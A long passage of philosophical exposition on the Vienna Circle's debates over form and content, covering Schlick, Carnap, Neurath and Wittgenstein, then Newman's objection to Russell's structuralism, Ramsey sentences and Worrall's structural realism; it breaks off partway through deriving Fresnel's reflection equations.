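Schlick still held that having a content is not yet knowledge, because knowing means recognizing. On his view, someone absorbed in looking at a blue sky knows nothing until they think "This is blue" and so compare the colour with what they learned to call by that name. He therefore objected both to Bertrand Russell's phrase "knowledge by acquaintance" and to his claim that we know much more about the form of nature than about its matter. The claim sounded to Schlick like regret over missing information, but he insisted that there are not two realms, one of which science is too weak to enter.

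It is doubtful whether Schlick was entitled to use the picture of the child and the drawings. The claim that each observer fills the frame with her own content is a claim about content, which he held to be inexpressible, and it even distinguishes one person's content from another's. Susan Stebbing, a London philosopher who had met Schlick there, soon asked in print how his doctrine of inexpressible content could be compatible with his principle about meaning.

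### "Guilty of a misuse of language"

Schlick saw the difficulty himself. At the end of the first lecture he says that he has been "guilty of a misuse of language", and that he is misusing it even in saying so. The word "content" is used as if it stood for content, which by his own account makes a sentence meaningless. Most of the lecture therefore consists of sentences that communicate nothing. He calls this harmless so long as we are aware of it. He uses the words as stimuli to put his listeners in a state of mind in which they will avoid certain mistakes.

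The *Tractatus* ends in a similar way. Wittgenstein says that anyone who understands him will recognize his sentences as nonsense and throw them away like a ladder after climbing it. But his main concern was different from Schlick's. He says that a sentence can show, but not state, the logical form it shares with a fact. Schlick accepted this and added that we cannot express the content of experience, a view Wittgenstein apparently never held.

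The defence does not work very well for a lecture that offers arguments. A command on a parade ground can work without being true, but an argument needs premises that state something. A listener who stops asking about other people's experience of green will want to know whether she was right to stop, and she can't learn that from words that act only as a stimulus.

Schlick could have recast his doctrine as advice not to use "green" as a name for something that no test could bear on. But this advice doesn't imply that there is anything language cannot express. Or he could have said outright that experiences have qualities, that we can talk about these qualities in general terms, and that we cannot teach someone what a quality is like if she has never experienced it. That view is coherent, and probably what most people take him to mean, but it allows meaningful sentences about something other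 than structure.

Schlick never found a wording that satisfied him. Kegan Paul turned the manuscript down early in 1933, and when another publisher showed interest, he started rewriting it. In November he told a former assistant that he could not state his views in absolutely correct language, and that the traditional way of speaking made him feel he was hiding the full truth. In the original first lecture, he described content as the "stuff" that has the structure, and said that language cannot express it because language expresses things and does not transport them. Friedl and Rutte report that he repeated these sentences in the last revision but warned that such ways of speaking were misleading. In January 1935 he wrote that he would probably not publish the book, because its whole plan no longer matched his views. Feigl, who later broke with the Circle on this point, remembered Schlick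 admitting in conversation that the doctrine might be flawed.

### Carnap's translations

Schlick and Neurath argued about form and content at the Circle's meetings in the winter of 1932–33. Neurath had already attacked the last sentence of the *Tractatus*, which tells us to be silent about what we cannot speak of. He wrote that those who want to avoid metaphysics should be silent, but not "about something". Late in 1932 Carnap declared that the concept of the unsayable is empty and that one can speak about everything.

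In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap argued that philosophers often seem to be talking about things when they are really talking about words. For example, "Zoological questions concern the properties of animals" amounts to "Words for kinds of animals occur in zoological questions". Carnap called the first way of speaking the material mode and the second the formal mode. He used the material mode himself because it is often shorter and easier to understand. He accepted that ordinary scientific statements about animals really are about animals, but he required any sentence that belongs to no empirical science to be translatable into a sentence about words. If nobody could translate it, he held that it lay outside the language of science and there was nothing to discuss.

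He then printed a list of warning examples from the Circle and writers close to it. Friedl and Rutte find several that unmistakably point to Schlick. One of them says that an experience has a structure we can express and also an inexpressible content that we nevertheless know very well. Carnap's suggested translations of such sentences come out as plain contradictions:

| Material mode | Formal mode |
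|---|---|
| There are objects that have no designation. | Some designations of objects are not designations of objects. |
| There are facts that no sentence describes. | Some sentences are not sentences. |
| No word can designate the experience that "blue" designates. | "Blue", which designates an experience, does not designate an experience. |

The first translation would make some true sentences contradictory. Most grains of sand have no names, and we can say so without contradicting ourselves. There are also more points on a line than finite strings of letters, so no language with finite names could name every point, but we can still talk about all the points at once. Carnap gets a contradiction only because he replaces "object" with "designation of an object", when the original sentence was about objects without designations. The second translation has the same fault. Carnap admitted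 that his translations probably did not match what the authors had intended.

The third objection is closer to being right, but Schlick could reply that he never denied that content can have a name, only that the name conveys anything to someone who has not had the experience. But he also wrote that a sentence loses its meaning once we let "green" stand for content. If so, his own sentences about the content green seem to lose their meaning too, and Carnap's objection stands.

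Carnap could have offered Schlick a better translation of the claim that you can't explain green to the blind. The claim might mean that no words will put a person who has never seen into the state that a green leaf produces in sighted people. This is an ordinary empirical statement about human beings, and it contains no forbidden words. It preserves much of what Schlick's examples bring to mind, but it could turn out to be false, and Schlick wanted a tautology. Anyone already puzzled by redness will also say that it mentions the state but leaves out what being in the state is like. Carnap would have had to reply that this complaint is meaningless, so the translation would not have ended the dispute.

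### Psychology in the language of physics

Carnap and Neurath held that every meaningful scientific sentence, including those about experience, can be stated in the language of physics. This thesis is called linguistic physicalism. Carnap applied it to the mind in "Psychology in Physical Language" (1932), which A. J. Ayer reprinted in *Logical Positivism* (1959). The thesis does not require us to know much about the brain, because a description of the observable condition of somebody's body is already a physical description.

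Carnap illustrates the programme with graphology, the study of character from handwriting. A graphologist may find a script "full and juicy". We can find out which shapes make this impression by comparing many scripts. Perhaps such scripts have more rounded connections than angles, wider loops and thicker strokes. We can then define the impression geometrically, and the graphologist may go on using her own words. Carnap sees finding the physical conditions that correspond to a particular sort of green as the same task.

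Carnap began by defining states of mind as dispositions. "X is excited" means that X would react in certain ways if certain stimuli acted on X. Physicists first defined the refractive index of a substance the same way, by what happens to a ray of light that enters it, and later replaced that definition with a description of the substance's atoms. Carnap expected physiology to do the same for excitement one day. He also distinguished an experience from what people say about it. "A sees red" differs from "A says 'I see red'" because the first ascribes to A a bodily state that leads to the utterance only under certain conditions.

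The hard case is a sentence about oneself, such as "I was excited yesterday." My evidence may be that I remember being excited, or that I have seen yesterday's handwriting, photographs or films of myself. The same evidence supports the sentence "My body was yesterday in the condition that people call excitement," so Carnap concludes that the two sentences mean the same thing. He treats "I am excited now" the same way, since I can feel and see my hands trembling and hear my voice quaver.

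Some psychologists would object that they grasp something non-physical when they observe their own minds. Carnap accepts any method of observation but denies that psychologists can choose what their reports mean. Suppose psychologist A writes in a book that he was excited, and B reads it. B learns from the title page that A wrote the sentence, and from other evidence that A is reliable. He infers that if he had examined A's body at the time, he would have found it in a state of excitement. Carnap argues that B could never confirm anything else, and that if A's sentence were about something non-physical, it would be meaningless to everybody except A. He says that science in principle treats A's words like the movements of a voltmeter, as events from which one can infer other events.

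This is a good account of what B can find out. To make it an account of what the sentence means, Carnap needs the principle, which Schlick also used, that a sentence means only what we can test. They therefore agreed about everything one person can learn from another, but disagreed about whether there was any point in adding that A's excitement also has a content.

The account is less convincing for A himself. People do not normally observe their own bodies to find out whether they are excited or have toothache. Carnap could reply that A's feeling is also evidence for the physical sentence, but it is evidence only because the feeling and the bodily condition regularly occur together. If A felt very excited while his pulse, his hands and everything else anyone could measure remained calm, he would have evidence for the sentence about his excitement and against the physical sentence. It is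 hard to see how the two sentences could then mean the same thing.

### The reports on which science rests

The Circle used the term "protocol sentences" for the reports on which scientists base their theories. In his essay on psychology, Carnap still gave them a special status. He held that scientists may later withdraw "I am excited now" if it occurs as a sentence of the scientific system, but cannot reject it if it occurs as a protocol sentence, because testing starts from protocol sentences.

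Neurath thought this left one last place for private experience. In "Protocol Sentences" (1932) he proposed that a report should contain the observer's name and a word for perceiving. In his example, roughly, Otto reports at 3.17 that at 3.16 he said to himself that at 3.15 there was a table in the room which Otto perceived. This sentence is about a person, just as other sentences are about tables, and Otto has no special authority over it. If it conflicts with the rest of science, scientists can give up either the report or something else. Neurath compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea without ever taking it into dock. By 1934 Carnap also allowed scientists to reject protocol sentences.

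Schlick answered in "The Foundation of Knowledge" (1934). If sentences only have to agree with one another, he argued, a consistent fairy tale is as good as a work of history. Schlick thought science must make contact with reality somewhere, and that it does so in *Konstatierungen*, or affirmations, such as "Here now blue". People can understand such a sentence only by attending to what is in front of them, and in doing so they also see that it is true. Its certainty lasts only a moment, because once it is written down, "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything. Scientists therefore can't use affirmations as a store of facts to build on. Affirmations come at the end of a test, when somebody sees that a prediction has come true.

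The fairy-tale objection has some force. Carnap said that it is up to the observing physicist to state the protocol sentences. This describes laboratory practice, but it doesn't explain why a physicist should look through the telescope before writing anything down. Schlick's alternative also has problems, and Friedl and Rutte find it hard to reconcile with "Form and Content". In 1932 Schlick had said that the mere presence of blue is not knowledge, and that to recognize it as blue I have to compare it with what I learned earlier. If an affirmation involves such a comparison, it isn't certain, because the comparison can be mistaken, but if it involves none, it isn't knowledge by his earlier standard.

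### Schlick's change of mind in 1935

Schlick gave his fullest answer to linguistic physicalism in a 1935 essay on the relation between psychological and physical concepts. He agreed that we can translate sentences about experiences into physical language. But he now held that this is an empirical fact about our world, whereas for Carnap and Neurath it followed from what it is for a sentence to have meaning. Sight and touch lead us to the same judgements about the shapes of objects, and grief usually shows in people's behaviour, but things could have been otherwise.

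In the essay, as Friedl and Rutte describe it, Schlick imagines a world in which no laws connect the qualities of experience with behaviour. He thought a person in such a world could still have a "monological" language, one that she used only with herself. If that is possible, "I am sad" does not mean the same as any sentence about tears and posture, even though in our world the two go together so well that we can usually exchange one for the other. The case of the calm but excited man exposes the same gap in Carnap's argument.

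The argument also undermined Schlick's own earlier position. He had moved from the communication thesis to the knowledge thesis by assuming that all knowledge is communicable, but a person with a monological language would know things she could not tell anyone. In "Meaning and Verification" (1936), Schlick went further and pointed out that a person can imagine feeling pain when somebody else's body is hurt. Friedrich Waismann, who knew these discussions at first hand, commented that Schlick had described circumstances in which we would have access to another person's content, so the contrast between the communicable and the incommunicable had lost its original sense.

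Schlick did not publicly withdraw the contrast, and he had no need to, since "Form and Content" was still unpublished. In a text from 1936, the year he died, he still wrote that all objective statements about the external world convey only its structure. But by then he no longer treated the privacy of experience as a tautology.

### Wittgenstein's beetle

Wittgenstein influenced both sides of the dispute. Schlick had taken the picture theory from him, and in 1932 Wittgenstein accused Carnap of plagiarizing his ideas about physicalism, with Schlick relaying the messages between them. But within a few years of the London lectures, Wittgenstein had come to regard it as an error to say that a picture agrees in form with what it depicts, a claim on which the argument of Schlick's first lecture depends. Friedl and Rutte think that this change of mind may have contributed to Schlick's decision not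 to publish.

The best-known argument came later, in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose everyone has a box with something in it that we call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. Each box might then hold something different, or something that keeps changing, or even nothing. If these people still had a use for the word "beetle", it could not be to name what is in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how they used the word.

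Up to a point, Wittgenstein agreed with Schlick that content makes no difference to what we communicate. But Schlick also described content as something that each of us has and that language cannot express. Wittgenstein thought this was a mistake because it treats "pain" as the name of a hidden object. Carnap seemed to replace the hidden object with behaviour, and Wittgenstein did not want to do that either. He suggested that a child learns to say "I am in pain" as a new way of behaving when hurt, in place of crying, and that the words do not describe the crying.

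Many readers have felt that Wittgenstein left the sensation of pain out of his account. He denied this, and said the sensation was not a something, but not a nothing either. His beetle-in-a-box argument shows that a private object cannot explain how people share a word, but it does not show that people have no private sensations, or that one person cannot wonder what another's are like.

A related argument in the same book bears directly on Schlick's monological language. A man decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. On later days he can rely only on his memory to judge whether he is having the same sensation. Wittgenstein objects that whatever seems right to the man will then be right, so we cannot speak of "right" here at all. Ayer, who had attended the Circle's meetings as a young man, replied in 1954 that public checks have the same weakness. A traveller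 who doubts his memory of when a train leaves can consult the timetable, but he still has to recognize the figures on it. Every check eventually relies on an act of recognition that nobody has checked. If that is acceptable for the traveller, Wittgenstein needs a further reason to rule it out for the man with the diary.

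## Newman's objection that structure alone says almost nothing

In 1928, a year before the Vienna Circle's manifesto, the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman argued that anyone who knows only the structure of some part of the world knows almost nothing about it except how many things are in it. He was writing about Bertrand Russell, but the argument applies to everyone who literally means that we can know only structure.

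### How Russell got from perception to structure

Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, asked what perception can tell us about events nobody perceives. By a percept he meant something a person is directly aware of, such as a patch of colour or a musical note. When several people look at a table from different sides, their percepts differ but fit together by the laws of perspective, and we can arrange them around a centre where common sense puts the table. Russell assumed that unperceived events fill in the rest of this arrangement. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this to an inference about a large white screen. If treating a few small patches brings out pieces of a red pattern, and the pieces fit a set of concentric circles, we can reasonably think that the untreated parts contain the rest of the circles.

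To learn more about the unperceived events, Russell relied on the principle that different percepts have different causes. Someone who hears two notes at once, for example, receives two different stimuli. Notes form a series from low to high, so their stimuli must also form a series in some respect, but we cannot infer from the principle what that respect is. Nor can we assume that the causes are as simple as the percepts. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, mentions Russell's example of the sun, where many different events can produce a single percept, even through a powerful telescope.

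Russell concluded that "it is only structure that we can validly infer" from perceptions, and that structure is whatever mathematical logic can express. In Newman's paraphrase, we know about unperceived things what one could tell a blind man about a picture. The blind man in the Vienna Circle's manifesto understands optics in the same way. Unlike the Vienna authors, Russell thought that unperceived events had an intrinsic character, which physics does not reveal, and that we do know the qualities of our own percepts. He also drew support from the physics of his time, which, as Demopoulos and Friedman (1989) point out in *The Concept of Structure*, seemed to him to convey a more abstract kind of knowledge than classical physics or common sense.

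Newman knew Russell's book well. According to Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, Newman heard Russell give some of it as lectures in 1926 and helped with two chapters on points and space-time. He had also spent most of a year in Vienna, where Hahn was teaching logic. He saw why the view was attractive, and he thought that even "matter consists of atoms" could be a claim about structure. The London Underground consists of atoms in this sense, because the best way to describe it is with a plan of each station and a map that shows each station as a single dot.

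### Three objects and 512 relations

Any three objects, such as the Moon, a teapot and last Tuesday's thunderstorm, form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs of each object with itself. A relation on the three objects can be written as a list of pairs. Each of the nine pairs is either on the list or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations.

Some of these relations are strict linear orderings, which rank the objects without ties. The list (*a*, *b*), (*a*, *c*), (*b*, *c*) puts *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. There are three choices for first place, then two for second and one for third, so 6 of the 512 relations are rankings. All six exist if the three objects do. The statement "Some relation ranks these three things" is therefore true whatever the things are, and someone who hears it learns only that there are three of them.

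Rankings are not a special case. The 512 relations fall into 104 different patterns, and any three objects exhibit all 104. For larger collections, suppose somebody gives us a structure as a diagram of dots and arrows, and we have a collection with as many members as there are dots. Match the members with the dots one to one, in any way at all, and write *f* for the matching. Now define a relation *R* on the collection:

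*x* has *R* to *y* if and only if an arrow leads from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*).

This definition makes *f* an isomorphism, so the collection has the structure in the diagram with respect to *R*. The proof uses only the number of members in the collection.

A bare claim of structure does limit how many things there can be. Three things cannot fill four places in a ranking, and only an infinite collection can have a ranking in which every member has another one after it. But if the number of things is right, some relation with the claimed structure must exist, so the claim adds no information beyond that number.

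By contrast, "*Older than* ranks Anna, Ben and Clara" is false if Anna and Ben are the same age, so we have to find out whether it is true. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns a relation we have already singled out. Russell's candidate was causal continuity. Newman replied that if we know only its pattern, "causally continuous" just means some relation with that pattern, and such a relation was bound to exist. If we know more than the pattern, we know something about the external world that is not structural.

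### Russell's letter

Russell answered on 24 April 1928. He wrote that his statements about knowing nothing except structure were "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point" himself. He added that he had not meant what he said. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time and, in particular, that percepts can be co-punctual with unperceived events. Five events are co-punctual when they all share some region, and Russell thought we can perceive this relation among our percepts.

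Newman had suggested this repair. If we know from experience what it is for two events to be next to each other or to overlap, then we can make a risky claim about the pattern this relation forms among events we do not perceive. But Newman warned that we first meet the relation between percepts, and would have to stretch the concept to apply it inside an atom. And once a philosopher admits direct knowledge of one thing that is not structure, it is hard to say why there should not be more such knowledge. Newman sent Russell two long letters later that year, and Grattan-Guinness reports that Russell answered neither.

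The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 78793* (2011) says that Newman convinced Russell he was wrong about structure. Landini thinks Russell conceded much less. In the catalogued letter, Russell remarks that a claim about number is not quite so trivial if the number of events is finite, and Landini argues that he meant "not finite". On this reading, Russell took the objection to concern finite collections, which can be ranked in only one pattern, whereas infinite collections can be ranked in several. For example, the whole numbers can stand in their usual order, or 1 can come after all the others, which gives the series a last member. Since Russell had assumed infinitely many events, he could think his theory was safe.

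Even if Landini is right about what Russell had in mind, his reading does not answer Newman's objection. Both orders exist among the whole numbers, so claiming that some relation yields the second order is no more informative than claiming that some relation yields the first. Landini also admits that the typescript, which Russell corrected by hand, shows no sign of a missing word. But he is right that Russell kept the view that physics leaves the intrinsic character of events unknown. Russell could do so and still allow that we know one relation between events directly.

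### Carnap's founded relations

Carnap had run into the same difficulty in sections 153 to 155 of *The Logical Structure of the World*, where he tried to eliminate remembered similarity, his last non-logical term. He wanted to replace it with a description like "the relation for which such-and-such a theorem holds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the theorem that colours form a three-dimensional order as an example.

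But many relations satisfy any such theorem. Suppose a person has three experiences, and the second resembles the first and the third, which do not resemble each other. We might define similarity as the relation that connects one experience with two others but does not connect those two with each other. Three relations fit this definition, because any of the three experiences could be the one connected with the other two, but only one of these relations is similarity as the person experiences it. The same happens in a larger system when we keep the pattern but change which experience occupies each place in it. Carnap's problem is therefore that too many relations fit a structural description. This differs from Newman's theorem, which guarantees that at least one relation fits.

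Carnap's remedy was to consider only what he called founded relations. A relation is founded if the pairs of things it relates "have something in common that can be experienced". Similarity is founded, unlike the reshuffled versions of it, so he could define it as the one founded relation that satisfies the theorem. If "founded" is a word of logic, this definition contains only logical vocabulary, and no reference to private experience remains in science.

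Carnap's only argument that "founded" is a logical concept was that it is so general. Most logicians would now use Alfred Tarski's test, under which a notion is logical only if it stays the same however the objects are reshuffled. Transitivity passes, since a transitive relation remains transitive when other objects replace the original ones, but "founded" has to fail because Carnap introduced it to distinguish relations that have the same pattern. Understanding the word also requires knowing what it is for two experiences to have something in common, which a diagram cannot teach.

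The Encyclopedia concludes that Carnap's general method survives, because scientists can still define their concepts structurally in terms of one empirical relation. That seems right. But Carnap had also claimed that every scientific statement can be turned into one that contains only structure, and that claim depended on sections 153 to 155.

### Ramsey sentences

Scientists do not claim only that some pattern exists. They connect it with things they can observe, so one might hope that Newman's objection affects only an extreme view that nobody needs to hold. Frank Ramsey, another Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described in 1929 a way to state a theory that makes it possible to test this hope. Here is a theory with two lines:

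1. Everyone who drank from the well is infected.
2. Everyone who is infected gets a fever.

Suppose that we can observe who drank from the well and who has a fever, but not who is infected. To form the Ramsey sentence, we join the two lines, replace "is infected" with a variable, and put "there is some property" in front:

There is some property *X* such that everyone who drank from the well has *X*, and everyone who has *X* gets a fever.

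If *W* stands for drinking from the well and *F* for getting a fever, this is written ∃*X* [∀*x*(*Wx* → *Xx*) ∧ ∀*x*(*Xx* → *Fx*)]. The formula keeps the observational words but describes only the pattern of what we cannot observe.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, then everyone who drank from the well gets a fever. Conversely, if everyone who drank from the well gets a fever, then a property of the required kind exists, namely having drunk from the well. So the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "Everyone who drank from the well gets a fever", which contains no reference to infection.

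Suppose the well water contains a poison but no germs. The original theory is then false, but its Ramsey sentence is true. A rival theory that replaces "infected" with "poisoned" has the same Ramsey sentence. Real theories of infection and poisoning also differ in many ways that doctors can observe, such as whether the illness spreads. But when two theories differ only about what nobody can observe, their Ramsey sentences do not preserve the difference.

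William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman proved in 1985 that this holds generally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports, they showed that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows by logic and set theory, provided the world contains the right number of things. Jeffrey Ketland gave a more exact version in 2004. He used the notion of a model, a set of objects with relations on them that makes all the sentences of a theory true. In his version:

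The Ramsey sentence of a theory is true if and only if the theory has a model that is correct about everything observable and contains as many unobservable things as the world does.

The two-line theory doesn't require any particular number of unobservable things. If we added that every infected person carries an unobservable germ that nobody else carries, the theory would require at least as many unobservable things as people who drank from the well. Any unobservable things would meet this requirement, including particles in a distant star.

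A Ramsey sentence says more than how many things there are. It keeps a theory's observational words, so it can be false, and experiments can refute it. Newman's conclusion that structure tells us only the number of things applied to Russell's strict view, in which variables replace every word for the unperceived world and nothing links the pattern to what we perceive. People sometimes extend that conclusion to Ramsey sentences, a mistake that Ketland (2013) corrects in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* and finds even in the work of John Worrall, a leading defender of structural realism. But Ketland argues that someone who believes only a theory's Ramsey sentence still believes little more than a constructive empiricist, who accepts the theory as correct about observable things and suspends judgement on the rest. This is a problem for philosophers who wanted to be realists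 about structure.

### Carnap's second attempt

Carnap returned to the subject in the late 1950s and used Ramsey sentences to separate a theory's claim about the world from its stipulation about its own words. The Ramsey sentence expresses the claim. The stipulation is a conditional that philosophers now call the Carnap sentence: if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory. In the example, the Carnap sentence is that if some property belongs to everyone who drank from the well and only to people who get a fever, then infection is such a property. The two sentences together are equivalent to the original theory, and the Carnap sentence has no observable consequences of its own.

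In 1959 Carnap also proposed explicit definitions, by which infection would be *a* property that fits the theory. If several properties fit, there would be no fact about which of them is infection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* compares this with how mathematicians talk about the square roots of −1. No structural property distinguishes the two roots, but mathematicians call one of them *i* and calculate with it.

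Carnap could therefore accept the later theorems. He wanted theoretical words to express only observable content and structure, so he would not have considered what the Ramsey sentence omits a loss. A realist will object that doctors who found poison in the well would call the infection theory false, whereas on Carnap's account the word "infected" applies to some property that makes the theory true. Carnap's best answer is that doctors learned the word from a much larger theory, which poison does not fit.

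A further objection is that a theory seems to support predictions that its Ramsey sentence does not. Take the theory that everyone who is infected has a rash and a fever. Its Ramsey sentence is true by logic alone, because a property that nobody has will satisfy it. But someone who accepts the theory and sees a rash seems to have some reason to expect a fever. The Encyclopedia replies for Carnap that the Carnap sentence is certain, because it only fixes the meaning of words, so the theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same probability on any evidence and support the same predictions. The reply works, but it implies that this small theory is itself true by definition and gives no reason to expect a fever. That is plausible only if the word "infected" had no meaning before the theory.

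Carnap's late view also differs from the position of 1929. In 1928 he had tried to replace even "blue" with a structural description. Later he lists "blue" and "hot" among his examples of observational words, and he treats their meaning as complete without any theory. On this view, science can describe only the structure of unobservable things, and to do so it needs words whose meaning is more than structural.

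### Natural relations

Many philosophers reply that Newman's relation *R* is artificial. A list that ranks the Moon, a teapot and a thunderstorm does not correspond to any real connection between them. If we claim instead that some natural or causal relation has a certain structure, our claim could be false.

Newman foresaw this reply, which distinguishes real relations from fictitious ones. A fictitious relation's only property is that it holds between certain things. Newman answered that once we can name the things, we can find a real relation for any pattern. If one of four objects is called *a* and the others α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the first object with each of the others. The defender will say that such relations are real but unimportant. Newman objected that we can't compare relations for importance unless we know something about them besides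 which things they connect.

Stathis Psillos, a realist critic of structural realism, draws the same conclusion. He argues that we cannot tell from structure alone which relations are natural. This is too strong if it means that we must be able to identify the natural relation, since we can claim that one exists without knowing which it is. But we do need to understand the word "natural". If its meaning comes only from its place in the pattern, we can replace it with a variable too. The claim is then only that there is some way to mark relations as "natural" so that a marked relation has the structure in question, which Newman's argument shows is also trivial. Like "founded", "natural" must have a meaning that does not depend on its place in the pattern.

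Newman added that we would need evidence that natural relations do not exhibit every possible pattern, because if they did, restricting the claim to them would leave it as empty as before. Demopoulos doubts that the restriction captures what theories mean, because scientists can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

The restriction answers Newman if we may take "natural" or "causal" for granted. The Vienna position must then admit a small piece of knowledge that is not structural. The Vienna Circle would have found even this hard to accept, since its manifesto was meant to exclude ideas that could be given neither a logical definition nor a test.

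### Words for things seen and unseen

Ramsey sentences already keep the observational terms, but that is not enough to answer Newman's objection. In 2006 Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed that structural realists should also keep words such as "has mass" and "extended", which apply to observable and unobservable things alike. We still understand these words when the things are too small to see. In the example, we could say that everyone who drank from the well has something *inside* them that is *smaller than* a grain of sand and multiplies. This is a substantial claim, which would be false if they had drunk a poison instead. Russell's co-punctuality belongs to the same class of terms.

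Demopoulos answered that a version of the old result still holds, because the Ramsey sentence is now true if the theory is right about everything the retained words can express and there are enough things. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, turns this into a dilemma about the words still removed. If we could have defined them with the retained words, removing them loses nothing, but the theory never had any content beyond what the retained words express. If we could not, the Ramsey sentence fails to distinguish some situations that the theory distinguishes. Dewar thinks our best theories are of the second kind. For example, two different collisions between particles can set off the same detectors.

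The dilemma shows that some content is still missing, but what remains may be enough for a realist. Claims about the size, mass and position of unobservable things go well beyond constructive empiricism, so I would not call a view that keeps them anti-realist merely because it does not preserve a theory's exact vocabulary.

This is the most convincing reply to Newman, and it openly gives up the thesis that science contains only structure. We understand "inside" as a definite relation, not just as any relation with a certain pattern. The manifesto already needed something similar for its coordinating definitions, which tie the axioms of physics to real things. Newman's theorem implies that these ties cannot be purely structural.

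Newman's objection does not refute the claim about the blind man, however. Someone who has never seen can learn by touch what it is for one thing to be inside or longer than another. A blind person may therefore be able to understand all of physical optics, even though it contains more than structure.

### Fewer properties to choose from

Logicians can build the restriction to natural relations into the meaning of "there is some property" by adding to each model a list of privileged properties and relations and letting the variable *X* range only over these. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a structuralist may do this. Dewar does not see why the presence of privileged relations should count as non-structural. He argues that even if we allow it, comparing Ramsey sentences still gives the wrong answer about when two theories have the same structural content.

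If the list of privileged properties can contain anything, Ramsey sentences restricted to those properties can separate theories that are equivalent. Suppose one theory is "Something is *F*" and another is "Something is not *G*", where "*G*" can be defined as "not *F*". The theories differ only in which of two opposite words they treat as basic. Their Ramsey sentences are "There is a property that something has" and "There is a property that something lacks". If the only privileged property is one that everything has, the first is true and the second is false. This is a problem for structural realists, who want to say that a new theory can preserve the structure of an old one while changing its basic vocabulary.

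The obvious correction is to require that whenever some properties are privileged, so is every property that we can define from them. But then different theories can have equivalent Ramsey sentences. Consider the theory that everything is either an electron or not an electron, and the theory that all quarks are fermions. Only the first is trivial. Yet the Ramsey sentence of the second requires only that there are properties *X* and *Y* such that everything with *X* has *Y*, and we can make this true by choosing the same property twice.

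The correction also threatens to bring back Newman's original problem. Carnap's railway map is irregular enough to give every station its own description, which lets him dispense with names. But we can then define any set of stations by joining descriptions with "or", and any relation, however artificial, by listing pairs of descriptions. Every relation therefore counts as privileged, and the restriction excludes nothing. Melia and Saatsi, who made this point about qualitative properties, think that worlds with enough symmetry to avoid the problem are extremely rare.

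One could limit the length or complexity of definitions, but Dewar does not think further adjustments will help. Looser requirements bring back the first kind of error, and stricter ones leave the second in place.

### Doing without Ramsey sentences

Defenders of ontic structural realism, such as James Ladyman and Don Ross, hold that structure is fundamental in the world. They reject Newman's premise that a relation is just a list of the things it connects. If they are right, a list can exist without a corresponding relation, and Newman's proof fails. But their reply also changes what "structure" means. A relation now involves something beyond the pairs it connects, and the logical pattern that Carnap and Russell had in mind does not include it.

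Dewar proposes that we define when two theories have the same structural content, rather than look for a sentence that contains a theory's structural content and nothing else. He suggests that two theories have the same structural content if each can be translated into the other and back again to give the original. The theories about infection and poison meet this criterion, because we only need to swap two words. "Everyone who drank from the well gets a fever" does not have the same structural content as either. We can translate "infected" as "drank from the well", but when we translate back we have lost the possibility that someone caught the infection elsewhere. Unlike the Ramsey sentence, this criterion keeps a theory about something unobserved distinct from a summary of the observations.

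The criterion is less clearly useful to someone who holds that science describes only structure, because it compares theories with one another but does not explain what makes a theory true of the world. Dewar also suggests that the translation may have to leave observational words unchanged. Otherwise, "fever" could be exchanged for any other word that preserved the pattern, and a theory about illness might count as the same theory as one about the weather.

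## Structural realism and how it differs from the Vienna position

Most philosophers who now hold that science reveals only structure came to this view for different reasons than the Vienna Circle did. John Worrall proposed it in 1989 to explain how physicists can make surprisingly good predictions with theories they later abandon.

### Success and abandoned theories

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Their main argument starts from successful predictions. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a prize. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. If Fresnel had been completely wrong about light, this would have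 been an amazing piece of luck. Hilary Putnam made the general argument in 1975, when he wrote that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle.

Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all of space, but physicists no longer believe the ether exists. In 1981 Larry Laudan argued that the history of science contains many theories like this, which worked well although their central terms referred to nothing. On this argument, today's theories are no different in kind, so we should expect physicists to drop some of the central entities of these theories too.

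The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few clear cases of successful but false theories are enough to challenge realism, though one can object that this induction is weak because nobody knows what share of successful theories are false. If something other than truth explains why the ether theory worked, it may also explain why the theories we believe now work.

Worrall looked at what physicists kept when they moved from Fresnel's theory to James Clerk Maxwell's, and concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Some realists say instead that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Worrall thought this missed the problem, because by similar reasoning Aristotle was talking about paths through curved space-time when he discussed falling bodies, and that doesn't make his account of them any truer.

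### From Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field

When light strikes a window at an angle, some of it bounces off and the rest enters the glass and bends. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the corresponding angle inside the glass. Fresnel found how strong the reflected wave is for each of two polarisations, that is, directions of vibration. If the wave vibrates parallel to the surface, then

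*R*/*I* = −sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*).

If it vibrates in the plane that contains the rays, then, apart from a choice of sign,

*R*/*I* = tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*).

Here *I* and *R* are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves, and brightness depends on the square of the amplitude. The minus sign means that reflection turns the wave upside down.

We can get the first equation from two assumptions about the ether. The ether does not tear at the surface, so its displacement must match on both sides. If *X* is the amplitude in the glass, this gives

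(1) *I* + *R* = *X*.

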